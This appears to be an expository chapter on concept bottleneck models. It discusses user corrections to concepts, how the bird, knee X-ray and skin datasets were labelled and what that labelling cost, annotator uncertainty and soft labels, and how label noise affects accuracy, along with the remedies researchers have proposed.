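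Almudévar and colleagues found that the error of ordinary concept bottleneck models can increase as a user corrects more concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports pronounced dips in accuracy partway through a series of corrections to jointly trained soft models. Both attribute the effect to leakage, since correcting a concept also overwrites the extra information carried in its value.

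### Changing a value, learning a fact, treating a knee

When the radiologist sets the spur value to 1, she changes one number in the model's calculation. This is easily confused with finding out that a patient has a spur, or with physically adding or removing one.

Finding a spur should usually change the estimates for other concepts too. If spurs and sclerosis tend to occur together, a doctor who finds a spur will also consider sclerosis more likely. An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts each concept separately from the image, so correcting the spur leaves sclerosis at 0.5. If the correction had also raised sclerosis to 0.8, the score in the knee example would have been 3.6 instead of 3.3.

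Park's model makes this kind of update. It learns a set of typical combinations of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body", and estimates how well each one fits the photograph. When a user corrects a concept, the model uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the combinations that agree with the correction, which changes its estimates of the other concepts. When the concepts with probabilities closest to 0.5 were corrected first, five corrections brought the accuracy on the birds to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary hard model. The birds suit this method unusually well because all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so one label reveals many others. On everyday photographs of ten kinds of object, with concept labels from a vision-language model, the average accuracy over the whole series of corrections was 84.5% for Park's model and 81.9% for the hard one.

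As the example of swelling showed, the weights in the head describe what goes together in the data, not what causes what, so they can't be relied on to predict the effect of treating the knee. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) propose arranging the concepts in a graph of causes and effects, so that changing one concept affects only the concepts that depend on it. Such a model can address questions about treatment, but only if the graph is right, and their automatic procedure builds the graph from observed data with the help of a language model. Koh and colleagues see it as an advantage that their models need no such graph.

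### When the background changes

A standard network can learn to recognise a species by the background in its photographs. To test whether concepts protect against this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, they gave each species its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test data, they shuffled the backgrounds, so all robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

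The standard network got 62.7% of the test photographs wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The concept models probably did better because species share concepts. Each species label went with exactly one type of place, but the researchers had kept only concepts that occur in at least ten species. "Black wing" therefore appeared in front of at least ten types of place, so no single background could substitute for it.

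The protection was only partial, because the bottleneck models still got almost half of the photographs wrong. Their average concept error was about 7%, roughly twice as high as on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues stress that the result depends on the concepts and on the kind of change. If every bird with a black wing had appeared in a forest, a model could have learned to predict the concept "black wing" from the background, just as models learn to predict species from it.

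Correcting the concepts can partly make up for poor images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random specks to the test photographs and then corrected the concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model given all the true concept values was as accurate on the speckled images as on the clean ones, because its head received the same numbers in both cases. This did not hold for several newer models, whose heads also receive other information from the image to make up for missing concepts. The specks distorted that information too, and correcting the concepts did not repair it.

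### Concept labels in place of training examples

Concept labels might also reduce the number of examples a model needs. Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random portions of the data. On the knee X-ray task, the sequential model needed about 25% of the data to match the standard network trained on all of it.

Training on a quarter of the data takes fewer x-rays but more labels. The full training set has 21,340 observations, each with one grade. A quarter of it is about 5,300 observations, and labeling ten concepts for each adds about 53,000 labels to the grades. The tradeoff is worthwhile if new cases are hard to get, for example because they require an invasive procedure, and if a doctor who is already looking at the image can label the concepts with little extra work.

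There was no comparable gain on the bird task. The standard network and the joint model were more accurate than the other two at every training set size, and the joint model was only slightly ahead of the standard network when data were scarce. One possible reason is that each training bird's concept labels follow entirely from its species. The labels describe the species in more detail but add nothing about the individual photograph, whereas two knees with the same grade can have different spurs.

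A result from pathology also suggests that concept labels help most when training data is scarce. With 50 training cases, the model in *ConceptM³oE* (2026) reached an average F1 score across classes of 66.7 with concept labels and 56.4 without them. The advantage disappeared with the full training set.

Koh and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical account of when concepts help. Suppose the input consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise with variance σC², and the answer y is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σY². The standard model estimates the d weights from x to y directly. The independent bottleneck model estimates the weights from x to the concepts on one set of n examples, and those from the concepts to y on another set of n. A model's excess error is the amount by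 which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As n becomes very large,

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

The formula follows from the excess error in least-squares fitting, which is roughly the number of weights times the variance of the noise, divided by n. The standard model has d weights and is affected by both kinds of noise, so its excess error is d(σY² + σC²)/n. In the bottleneck model, the step from x to the concepts is affected only by the concept noise and contributes dσC²/n. The step from the concepts to y is affected by the other noise but has only k weights, so it contributes at most kσY²/n. The bound is the sum of these two contributions divided by the standard model's excess error.

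With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, σY² = 1 and σC² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10. Both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the bottleneck model needs about a tenth as many examples in each of its two sets to do as well as the standard model. If σC² is 1, the bound is 1.01/2, or about 0.5, and much of the gain is lost. If σC² is 10, the bound is 0.91 and hardly any gain remains.

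The bound relies on strong assumptions: everything is linear, the concepts are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts. It can't explain why the figure for the knees was 25%, and it doesn't apply if an important concept is missing.

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, studied three-layer linear networks and found that a concept bottleneck greatly changes the expected error on new data, whereas learning the concepts as a side task does not. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) proves that a model generalises better when only some of its middle values have to match concepts than when all of them do. This fits the bird results, where networks with more freedom were more accurate.

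In this model, σC² is variation in the concepts themselves that the input does not predict and that affects the answer. If some knees have larger spurs than the x-ray suggests, their grades are higher too. σC² does not include labeling errors, which change a concept's label but not the grade. In the same linear setting, random labeling errors would make the independently trained head learn weights that are too small. If the errors varied as much as the concepts do, the weights would be half their proper size, and collecting more examples with the same kind of errors would not correct them. Sequential training would avoid this particular bias because its head learns from the predictions of g, in which random errors average out as the data grow.

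## Collecting concept labels from people, and what it costs

Koh and colleagues trained their models on labels that others had collected. The bird labels came from computer-vision researchers who wanted a hard test for recognition programs, and the knee labels came from a medical study that follows patients over several years. Koh and colleagues reworked both sets before training. What their models learned as "black wing" or "bone spur" therefore depends on who gave the labels, what they were asked, and how their answers were later reworked.

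### How the birds got their labels

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers built the bird collection, usually abbreviated CUB. They took 200 species names from an online field guide, searched the photo site Flickr for pictures, and had several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check each picture. The 312 yes-or-no attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds. They fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 choices. Each group was one question on the form, so a worker answered 28 questions about a photograph instead of 312.

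Five workers marked the position of each body part, and the researchers took the median. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (Wah, Branson and colleagues) reports that only one worker per photograph labelled the attributes. The worker could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", or choose "not visible". The public files include these certainty marks, and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) later added finer ones in a relabelling called CUB-S. Developers rarely train on either set.

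The workers were not birders, and they disagreed about similar colours such as red and reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph was given that label. They then kept only the attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112.

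The original answers amount to 3,677,856 yes-or-no values (11,788 photographs × 312 attributes). The 112 remaining attributes give 1,320,256 labels (11,788 × 112). But all photographs of a species, about 59 on average, now have the same values, so there are only 22,400 separate values (200 species × 112 attributes), and the other 1.3 million labels are copies.

Majority voting is very good at removing careless errors. If each worker independently got "black wing" wrong one time in five, the chance of a wrong majority among 59 workers would be less than one in a million. Voting is much worse at handling disagreement about words. If 45% of the workers call a belly red, 45% call it reddish-brown and 10% call it brown, no colour has a majority, so the species gets no belly colour label.

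In one experiment in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (2014), a program identified birds only from people's yes-or-no answers and ruled out every species whose description contradicted an answer. When the answers always matched the description, about eight questions were enough to pick out one species from 200. With real workers' answers, accuracy levelled off at around 20%, because people disagreed about colours such as brown and buff, and a single mismatch permanently eliminated the right species. Most individual answers may still have matched the descriptions. If eight independent answers all have to match and each one does so 82% of the time, the program succeeds in 0.82⁸, or about 20%, of cases.

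### One label per species or one per photograph

Each knee x-ray has its own labels (instance-level). After the vote, all photographs of a bird species share the same labels (class-level), so anyone who knows the species can fill in all 112 values without looking at the photograph.

Koh and colleagues consider this approximation mostly true for CUB, except where part of the bird is hidden or its looks depend on sex or age. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, 40 of black-winged males and 20 of brown-winged females. After the vote, all 60 birds are labelled as having black wings. Training then penalises a model for correctly finding no black on a female's wing. The model will do better if it recognises the species by its beak and answers "black wing" every time, and nothing in the training stops it from doing the same with the males. Its concept accuracy would then be high because it reproduces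 the species description, even if it cannot detect wing colour.

Hidden parts raise a similar problem. A bird whose tail is behind a branch is still labeled with its species' tail pattern, so the model has to predict something the photograph doesn't show. Koh and colleagues did not use the visibility marks in training but did use them when simulating corrections. If a part was hidden, they set its concepts to "absent" regardless of the species description, because a person looking at that photograph could not have supplied the real value.

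Class-level labels also limit what an independently trained head can learn. The head trains on the true concept values, and the bird dataset has at most 200 distinct sets of these, one per species. Thousands of photographs therefore teach it no more than a 200-row table would. No training example records how an individual bird differs from the standard description of its species.

The notes that accompany *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* describe a file that gives, for each species and attribute, the percentage of the time people thought the attribute was present. A value of 60% preserves more information than a "yes", but it could mean that 60% of the birds have the attribute, or that all of them have it and 40% of the workers missed it.

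Class-level labels don't work for concepts that vary between images of the same class. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, has 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The same person may smile in one photograph and not in another, so a labelling company marked each photograph separately, for a total of about eight million labels.

### What a zero means in the knee data

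The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). Koh and colleagues describe how they were graded for severity, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two expert readers graded each x-ray. A third reader stepped in if the first two disagreed about whether the grade was at least 2 (the usual threshold for osteoarthritis) or about the direction of change between visits. If the third reader agreed with neither, all three met to settle on a grade. For other disagreements, such as between a 2 and a 3, the more senior reader's grade stood.

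Two readers also graded joint space narrowing, but only one graded everything else, including eight of the model's ten concepts. The answer's label is therefore better checked than the labels for most of the concepts that are supposed to explain it.

Radiologists graded joint-space narrowing for all participants, but they graded the other 16 of the 18 features only for people who had a grade of at least 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Following an earlier study, Koh and colleagues entered zeros for the ungraded knees. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean that a radiologist looked and found none, or that nobody graded the feature.

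These zeros led the researchers to merge grades 0 and 1, because most x-rays with those grades had no recorded features to tell them apart. The models therefore predict one of four grades, although the radiologists used five.

Some features, including joint-space narrowing, had values such as 1.2 or 1.4, where the decimal recorded progression over time. Koh and colleagues also cut these decimals off, because the model gets only one x-ray, which doesn't show how the knee looked a year earlier.

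The eight features they dropped as too rare were cysts at four places in the joint, calcium deposits in the cartilage at two, and worn-away bone at two. Including these features had also made the grade predictions worse.

### Labels from reports and from dermatologists

CheXpert is a set of chest x-rays with labels for 14 findings. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' existing reports, so no one had to look at the images again. Collins and colleagues used "no finding" as the task label and the other 13 as concepts, so the task label follows from the concepts almost by definition.

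Some CheXpert labels are marked "uncertain". Collins and colleagues point out that this can reflect either the radiologist's doubt about the patient or the software's difficulty interpreting the report. They set uncertain values to 0.5 and unknown ones to 0, so here too a zero may stand for missing information. Radiologists writing reports for colleagues probably leave out some minor findings, so if a report doesn't mention a finding, that is only weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

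For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), a dermatologist with six years of experience looked at photographs of skin diseases and marked which of 48 clinical terms applied to each. Of 3,690 photographs from one existing collection, 3,230 were labeled and 460, or one in eight, were discarded as unusable. The researchers added 656 photographs from a second collection with a wider range of skin tones.

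Other dermatologists checked the labels in two ways. In the first, one dermatologist reviewed 323 photographs with the concepts already marked and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 marks, or 97.6%. This reviewer only confirmed the marks that seemed right, so the check could find wrong marks but not missing ones. In the second, two more dermatologists labelled 956 photographs independently, and their labels agreed with the original ones 94% of the time. This may be weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because a typical photograph had only three or four of the 48 concepts. If the 94% counts every concept for every photograph, someone who marked nothing would have reached about 93%.

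### Who decides what is on the list

The vocabulary for the knees and the skin photographs comes from medical practice. For SkinCon, two dermatologists picked terms their profession uses to describe common lesions, consulted a standard textbook, and approved the whole list before labelling began. Because dermatologists learn these terms in training, Daneshjou and colleagues did not have to write detailed definitions for the labeller.

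A good clinical definition can still be hard to apply to a photograph. A plaque is a raised area more than 1 cm wide and less than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high. A doctor can measure these dimensions on a patient, but a labeller working from a photograph without a scale has to guess. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging size from an image is subjective.

Medical vocabularies also tend to be narrow. Two earlier skin datasets each have seven concepts, all signs of melanoma, whereas the SkinCon terms apply to many diseases. Labels from a narrow list are more relevant to one diagnosis but of little use for later projects.

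Other tasks, such as identifying popular jokes, have no checklist that a profession has agreed on. Koh and colleagues describe how Cheng and Bernstein (2015) had crowdworkers produce the concepts themselves. The workers saw pairs of examples, which the system chose adaptively, and named something that distinguished them. Cheng and Bernstein then used the concepts to train models that recognised the artist of a painting, told honest reviews from deceptive ones, and identified popular jokes.

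Asking people to compare pairs of examples makes the concepts more likely to help with the task. If the task is to tell two artists' work apart, someone describing a single painting may mention its sky, which doesn't help if both artists painted skies. They are more likely to mention the brushwork when comparing two paintings. But workers can only name differences they notice, and an art historian might notice others. A language model can also write the list of concepts.

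However people choose the list, they can use only concepts that have enough examples. Daneshjou and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the skin concepts and found that accuracy stopped improving at about 50 examples per concept. Only 22 of the 48 concepts had that many in the main collection. Redness appears in 2,139 of the 3,230 photographs, but a burrow, the track a parasite leaves in the skin, appears in five. At that rate, a dermatologist would need to review about 32,000 photographs to find 50 burrows.

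### What the labels cost

The cost of labelling is a product of five numbers:

cost = examples × questions per example × time per question × hourly pay × readings per question.

CUB has 11,788 photographs and 28 attribute groups, which makes 330,064 group questions. Wah and colleagues measured an average of 7.64 seconds (± 5.38) for a yes-or-no attribute question. At that rate, labeling would take about 3.6 minutes per photograph and 700 hours for the collection. This assumes that group questions take no longer, but they can have up to 15 choices, so the estimates are probably low.

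The table's pay rates, $10 an hour for a crowdworker and $100 for an expert, are also assumptions, chosen as round numbers for illustration rather than taken from measured wages. The table also assumes that experts answer at the same speed as crowdworkers.

| Estimate for CUB | Questions | Hours | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 questions per photograph | 330,064 | 700 | $7,000 | $70,000 |
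| The same, with three workers each | 990,192 | 2,100 | $21,000 | $210,000 |
| 312 separate questions per photograph | 3,677,856 | 7,800 | $78,000 | $780,000 |
| 28 questions on a tenth of the photographs | 33,006 | 70 | $700 | $7,000 |
| 28 questions per species | 5,600 | 12 | $120 | $1,200 |

The price Kumar and colleagues paid for face labels, just under four cents each, gives a rough check on the $7,000 estimate. At four cents an answer, the 330,064 bird questions would cost about $13,200, which is roughly twice the estimate but of the same order of magnitude.

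Neither figure includes the time spent choosing the concepts, building the form, checking the answers or settling disagreements. For the knees, disagreements could require a third radiologist and a meeting.

The table shows how much the labeling time depends on the form of the question. Grouping the attributes cuts the time by a factor of 11 if a group question takes as long as a yes-or-no question. Having several people answer each question multiplies the time, which may be why the attributes got only one worker per photograph. The same project could use five workers for the body parts because Wah and colleagues found that a click on a body part takes only about 3 seconds. At that rate, having five workers label 15 parts in each of 11,788 photographs takes about 740 hours, slightly more than the single set of attribute answers.

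The last row is the most awkward for CUB because the majority vote reduces the crowdworkers' answers to a description of each species. A birder with a field guide could have written such descriptions in about 12 hours, for $1,200 by this estimate, and would probably have made fewer mistakes. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* mentions that field guides also make it possible to add a new species without asking people about its photographs. Paying for answers about every photograph makes sense if the model will learn from differences between individual birds, but the vote discards those differences.

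When the differences do matter, people can still label only some of the examples. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of images that have concept labels and a larger set that have only task labels. For each image without concept labels, the method estimates them by averaging the labels of the most similar concept-labelled images, giving closer matches more weight. It makes a second estimate from how well each concept matches the different regions of the image, and training brings the two estimates into agreement.

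Across four datasets, models trained with concept labels for 10% of the data had on average 2.44% lower concept accuracy and 3.93% lower task accuracy than the best method trained on all the labels. This is less surprising where the labels are class-level, because all photographs of a species then share the same concept values, and labelling one gives the labels for the rest.

A developer who already has a trained network may need even fewer labels. Daneshjou and colleagues took a skin-cancer classifier and found a direction in its activations for each of 22 concepts, using 50 photographs with the concept and 50 without. They trained a weighted sum of the 22 concept scores to predict whether a lesion was malignant. On the second collection of photographs, the weighted sum had an area under the ROC curve of 0.639, compared with 0.595 for the original classifier.

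Both scores are low, and the concepts may not be the reason for the improvement, because the new model was also trained on almost 2,800 more photographs with diagnoses. The directions also required more labeling than their 2,200 examples, because the dermatologist had to label thousands of photographs to find 50 of each rarer concept.

### When a doctor is already looking

Koh and colleagues suggest that concept labels are a bargain when a doctor is already looking at the image. Whether they are depends on how the cost of the labels compares with the cost of the case.

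If one graded x-ray costs G and adding ten concept labels to it costs K, the data for a standard network trained on n x-rays costs nG. A bottleneck model that needs only a quarter as many x-rays, as the knee model did, has a data cost of (n/4)(G + K). This is less than nG if K < 3G, so the concept labels are worth buying if they cost less than three times as much as the graded x-ray.

Suppose the x-rays are already in an archive, a radiologist takes a minute to open and grade one, and each concept takes 7.64 seconds to label, as it did for the crowdworkers. Grading the full training set of 21,340 x-rays would take 356 hours. Grading a quarter of them and labelling ten concepts in each would take 202 hours, a saving of more than 40%. But if the archive already contains the grades, the concept labels add more than 110 hours without saving any. If each new case requires a biopsy, getting the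 grade takes so long that the time for the concept labels hardly matters.

By this measure, the bird concepts were not worth the effort of labeling. The species name came from the search term, so workers only had to check the picture, but labeling the attributes took several minutes. The concepts also did not noticeably reduce the number of photographs needed.

The knee labels also came from people whose job was to grade x-rays for research, so they don't show that doctors supply such labels during their ordinary work. *H1-antihistamines are associated with lower prevalence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, which uses data from the same project, describes a central reading of the x-rays at Boston University, separate from the readings at the clinics. Although the central readers had every x-ray, most of the features are available only for participants with established disease. The researchers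 may have considered the others too healthy to be worth grading, but including everyone would have been easy if the extra labels had taken almost no time or money.

CheXpert comes closer to the situation Koh and colleagues have in mind, since the radiologists wrote their reports as part of their normal work. The labels took none of their time, but many are uncertain or missing. To get a definite answer for all 14 findings, a hospital could ask its radiologists to fill in a form with each report. At 7.64 seconds per finding, that would add almost two minutes to every x-ray, including those of healthy patients, for whom a radiologist might otherwise write a single line.

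## Annotators' mistakes and doubts

A label for a bird's belly can look wrong for three reasons. The worker may have clicked "blue" by accident. The belly may be a colour that some people call red and others call rufous, a reddish-brown. Or a branch may hide the belly in the photograph, so nobody can tell its colour. Asking more workers would correct the accidental click and show how many people choose each colour name, but it would only add guesses about the hidden belly.

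A yes-or-no label doesn't show why a worker marked a concept absent. "Red belly: absent" could mean that the worker saw another colour, preferred another word or saw no belly at all. Koh and colleagues treated hidden parts as absent when they simulated corrections, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) measured the effect. The test used only bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. But the species error rose to more than seven times its original level as corrections accumulated. A black tern has black wings even if the photograph doesn't show them, so entering "black wing: absent" counts as evidence against the right species.

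Training can also make a correct label wrong. Developers routinely crop training images at random to add variety. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that a crop may cut off a bird's belly while the image keeps the label "white underparts".

### Labels that express doubt

A soft label gives the probability that a concept is present, such as 0.7 for "red belly". Training can use the same cross-entropy loss as before, where c is the label and p the model's predicted probability:

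loss = −[c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p)].

If c is 1, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. If c is 0.7, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and it rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99. The model therefore learns to predict a probability close to the label c.

Averaging many people's yes-or-no answers produces soft labels, but it can conceal doubt. If everyone is 51% sure that a belly is red, everyone answers "red" and the average is 1. The alternative is to ask each person for probabilities. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and Weller did this for the class labels of everyday photographs. Their 248 participants named the most likely class and, if they wished, the second most likely, with a probability for each. They also ruled out impossible classes. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%", the researchers spread the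 other 10% over the classes not ruled out. Networks trained on about six such answers per photograph performed about as well as networks trained on 51 single-choice answers, but each answer took much longer to give.

Asking people again also corrects old mistakes, so a gain from soft labels may come from those corrections. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects in ordinary digit classifiers, not concept bottleneck models. About six people per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained networks on the old labels, the new majority answers and the new soft labels.

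For handwritten digits that people disagreed about, switching to the new majority answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points, depending on the network. Soft labels added another 0.9 to 4.9 points. In a second dataset, made up of computer-generated blends of two digits, people's majority answer differed from the original label, which came from a model, for about a third of the images. Where people all agreed, correcting the labels raised accuracy more (9.0 to 14.8 points) than making them soft did (4.0 to 7.1).

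Soft labels helped most clearly by bringing the networks' probabilities closer to people's. The distance between the two was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. For the disputed handwritten digits, it fell in the strongest network from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. Networks trained on the model-generated labels showed almost no tendency to be unsure where people were.

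### What "probably" means

The crowdworkers who labelled CUB could mark an answer as "probably" right. To turn this into a soft label, a developer has to choose a number for "probably" and decide which other options share the remaining probability. Collins and colleagues tested both choices, mostly on concept embedding models. These represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix the lists in proportion to the concept's probability. The researchers focused on these models because ordinary concept bottleneck models performed even worse with uncertain answers.

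Suppose a worker describes a beak as "probably dagger-shaped", and the developer takes this to mean 70%. Under a narrow reading, the other 30% goes to a similar shape, such as "pointed", and "rounded" stays at zero. Under a broad reading, the worker is equally unsure about every option, so each of the others gets 30%. For belly colour, which has 15 options, the broad reading gives a total of 0.7 + 14 × 0.3 = 4.9, which implies that a belly has almost five colours on average.

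Corrections helped the models much less under the broad reading, probably because that reading discards what the worker did know. The number used to represent an answer of "probably" also mattered, sometimes a great deal.

Corrections worked much better when Collins and colleagues averaged the soft labels of all workers who had labelled the same species. Averaging reduces noise, but it also adds information about the species that the photograph may not show and that a real user looking at one bird might not be able to supply.

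### Asking people for probabilities

To find out what people actually believe, Collins and colleagues built UElic, a tool that shows an image, a question and all the possible answers. The participant selects the plausible answers and drags a bar to set the probability of each. The researchers used UElic to create a dataset called CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid them $9 an hour, plus a bonus that brought everyone to $10. Each person answered all 28 attribute questions for two birds, giving 4,984 soft annotations. About half of the photographs were ones the models had repeatedly misclassified.

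The answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100%. The bars started at 50, so some of the answers at 50 may mean only that the participant did not move the bar. Answers about eye colour varied little between people, but those about size and the colour of the upperparts varied more. Participants also gave substantial probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had dropped from the concept list, so the 112 remaining concepts miss some of what people notice.

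On average, participants underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones, compared with how often the options were actually present. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by selecting only a few options, which left the rest at zero, and by rounding high probabilities up to 100%. Most participants had a low average calibration error, partly because they correctly gave many easy zeros to rare colours such as purple, but a few were very poorly calibrated.

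The researchers compared participants' answers with the original CUB labels averaged over each species, and they stress that these labels are not definitive. Errors in these labels would produce the same pattern even if people were perfectly calibrated. For example, a participant who correctly gives "black wing" a probability of zero for a brown-winged female appears to have underestimated it if most birds of her species have black wings. The participants may therefore have been less overconfident than the comparison suggests.

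### Corrections from people who are unsure

Before using real answers, Collins and colleagues tested artificial doubt on a counting task. Each example had ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the model had to count the ones. The concepts were the values of the individual digits. To control the doubt with a setting δ, the researchers gave each one a random label between 1 − δ and 1, and each zero a random label between 0 and δ. At δ = 0.6, for example, a one could have a label as low as 0.4. They also blended each digit with an example of the opposite digit to match its label.

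Models trained on labels without uncertainty benefited much less from uncertain corrections, especially at high values of δ. Training on uncertain labels helped, even when the amount of uncertainty differed from that in the corrections, but models trained with too much uncertainty did worse.

Results on the chest x-rays in CheXpert were more mixed. The researchers used the dataset's own "uncertain" marks, and corrections worked better when these marks had a value above zero, because the model could then distinguish "uncertain" from "absent". Changing the marks' value in training made little difference, perhaps because only 5% of the labels are marked "uncertain".

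Real answers from CUB-S were harder for the models to use. Some corrections changed a right species prediction to a wrong one. The researchers also gave the models the answers in a nearly ideal order, using the true species to test which remaining answer would help most. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last answers lowered it again. Training on the uncertain labels from the original CUB reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

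In the simplified knee model, a radiologist who accurately reports her doubt can make the prediction worse. Suppose the model correctly gives a bone spur a probability of 0.95, but the radiologist finds the image unclear and replaces that value with 0.6. With a weight of 3 on the spur, the score for severe arthritis drops by 3 × 0.35 = 1.05.

### What wrong labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of labeling mistakes by adding them on purpose. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and replaced task labels with random other classes at the same rate. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as both kinds of error together.

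With the original labels, the independently trained bird model predicted 74.3% of species and 96.5% of concepts correctly. The table shows how this model and a jointly trained one performed with corrupted labels.

| Labels corrupted | Independent: species right | Independent: concepts right | Joint: species right | Joint: concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
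| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

The independent model's concept accuracy falls from 96.5% to 91.6%, which raises the number of wrong concepts per photograph from about four to more than nine out of 112. The joint model identifies far more species correctly, and those answers may still be useful. But at 40% corruption it gets little more than half of the concepts right, much worse than if it always answered "absent", so its explanations are not useful.

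Random flips are especially harmful to rare concepts. If 500 of 5,000 photographs show a black wing and 40% of the labels flip, 300 of the 500 keep the label "present", and 1,800 of the other 4,500 gain it. Only one "present" label in seven is then correct.

The losses were very uneven. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts were. At 20% corruption, accuracy was 66.5% on susceptible concepts and 99.0% on the rest. At 40%, the figures were 39.6% and 98.6%. The definition makes some gap inevitable, but this one is strikingly large. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the greatest weight in the head were all susceptible.

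Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that the damaged models predicted "absent" too often. They would then miss many of the features a species has, which are often the ones that identify it, while still being right about almost everything it lacks.

Correcting the concepts afterwards did not fully restore accuracy. With every concept set to its true value, the model trained on the original labels named 99.8% of species correctly, compared with 95.7% for the model trained with 20% corruption and 53.1% for the one trained with 40%. These results don't depend on the concept predictor, so the remaining errors come from the head, which was also trained on corrupted labels. For one sparrow, the weight of "grey back" almost disappeared at 40% corruption, while irrelevant concepts gained influence.

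Label errors lowered accuracy less with other datasets and models. On animal photographs, 30% corruption lowered the independent model's task accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 51 on the bird photographs. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), which studies training data and labels held at several separate sites, reports a loss of at most 3.2 points when 30% of the concept labels were wrong. In that study, wrong labels did more harm than missing ones, which suggests that omitting a doubtful label may be better than guessing.

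Concept bottleneck models seem to cope better with wrong task labels than ordinary networks do. *Measuring What Matters* tested both on judging whether boards of handwritten digits followed a set of rules. With 30% of the task labels flipped, the concept bottleneck model lost about five points of accuracy and the ordinary network lost about twenty. When the researchers wrote the known rules into the head instead of training the head, the wrong labels had no effect.

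### Training that tolerates wrong labels

The remedy that Park and colleagues propose has two parts. In training, they use sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w that still work well after a small change ε:

minimise over w the largest value of loss(w + ε), for all ε no longer than ρ.

A model that fits individual wrong labels often depends on finely tuned weights, so this requirement makes memorising them less likely. On the bird data, the method raised the independent model's accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% corruption, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It raised accuracy more, from 74.3% to 79.0%, when the researchers had not corrupted any labels. The method therefore improves accuracy in general, but recovers only a little of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

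The second part of the remedy is to correct the concepts that the trained model predicts with the least certainty. At 20% corruption, ten such corrections raised accuracy to 82.0% with ordinary training and 85.1% with sharpness-aware training. Correcting ten randomly chosen concepts gave 62.1% and 65.6%, so most of the recovery came from choosing the right concepts and having perfect answers for them. At 40% corruption, accuracy reached only 12.4% even with both parts of the remedy.

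Penaloza and colleagues instead change the loss. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization, adapts a technique for training language models on people's preferences. At each step, the model samples a concept value from its predicted probabilities, and training moves the model towards the recorded label only if the sampled value differs from it. The method assumes only that the label is better than the sampled value, not that it is correct.

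Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the model's score towards the label with strength 1 − p, while the new loss does so with an average strength of (1 − p)². At p = 0.9, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.01, so the new loss does much less to make the model more certain of a label it already predicts. At p = 0.1, they are 0.9 and 0.81, so a wrong label to which the model gives a low probability keeps most of its influence. The method's protection must therefore come mainly from not reinforcing errors that the model has begun to learn.

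In a more realistic test than uniform flipping, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the CUB labels that workers were most confident about and up to 40% of those they were least confident about. With the new loss, task accuracy was 79.3% and the area under the ROC curve for the concepts was 0.913, compared with 73.3% and 0.876 with the ordinary loss. The new loss also improved task accuracy on the unaltered labels, from 75.3% to 80.0%, although it made the concept predictions slightly worse on celebrity photographs.

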